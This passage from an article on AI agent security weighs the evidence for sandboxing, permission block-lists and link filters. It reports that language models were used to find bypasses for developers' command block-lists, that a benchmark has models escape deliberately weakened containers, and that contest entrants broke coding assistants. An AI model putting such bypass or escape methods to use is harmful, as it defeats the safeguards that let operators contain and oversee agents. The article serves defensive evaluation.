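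Vendors know things that outsiders cannot easily find out, such as how a product's layers fit together and whether anyone has exploited a flaw. Their descriptions can be useful even without numbers if they are precise. For example, OpenAI's explanation of how its index check works lets outsiders reason about what the check would miss. Vendors' claims about effectiveness should be read more cautiously. Google has not published the success rates from its tests of Gemini's defences, and the 84% fall in permission prompts that Anthropic reports for its sandbox measures convenience rather than security.

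### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks tends to overstate how well it works, because a real attacker who fails will change the attack. Of the three defences, sandboxing is the one for which the shortage of tests that allow for this is best documented. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of the environments in which AI agents run code. Five proposed ways to isolate an agent and six proposed systems of permissions. All 11 used attacks constructed by the same researchers who proposed the defence, and none tried the methods that other researchers had already used to defeat real policies. One of the isolation papers reports that its sandbox intercepted 100% of high-risk commands, but this is weaker evidence because the same person designed the sandbox and the test.

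A project called ShellSieve collected 1,709 block-lists (lists of forbidden commands) that developers had published on GitHub, presumably believing they worked. It had a language model propose ways around the lists and tested each proposal in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. Block-lists are easier to get around than allow-lists, so these figures don't carry over to a well-designed sandbox.

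SandboxEscapeBench, which the review also covers, does let models search for a way out of its containers. But the researchers put the weaknesses there on purpose, so the benchmark measures the models' skill at escaping more than the strength of any product's sandbox.

The Pwn2Own contest in Berlin in May 2026 was the nearest thing to an adaptive test of real products. Pwn2Own pays people to break into widely used software, and the Berlin event added a category for programming assistants. Contestants had to cross a security boundary while the assistant was doing an ordinary job, and the organisers excluded attacks that needed an unsafe mode. According to Rashidi, contestants demonstrated real flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Some attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws the vendors already knew about. The contest shows that skilled people with a financial motive can succeed, but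 not how often. It also tested whole products, without separating the sandbox from everything else.

Rashidi's review has no category for output sanitisation or link checks, but it is about running code, so the omission doesn't prove that nobody has tested them. *Silent Egress* tested a simple link filter, but its attacker never tried another domain. The best evidence of how well these two defences work against a persistent attacker still comes from individual researchers, such as the team that spent about three months working through Copilot's layers of defence.

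Better tests of permission systems need not take much work. Rashidi points out that researchers could run ShellSieve's existing collection of bypasses against the systems in the review without building anything new. The review is not exhaustive, and eight of its 17 categories contain a single paper, so it may have missed some tests of this kind.
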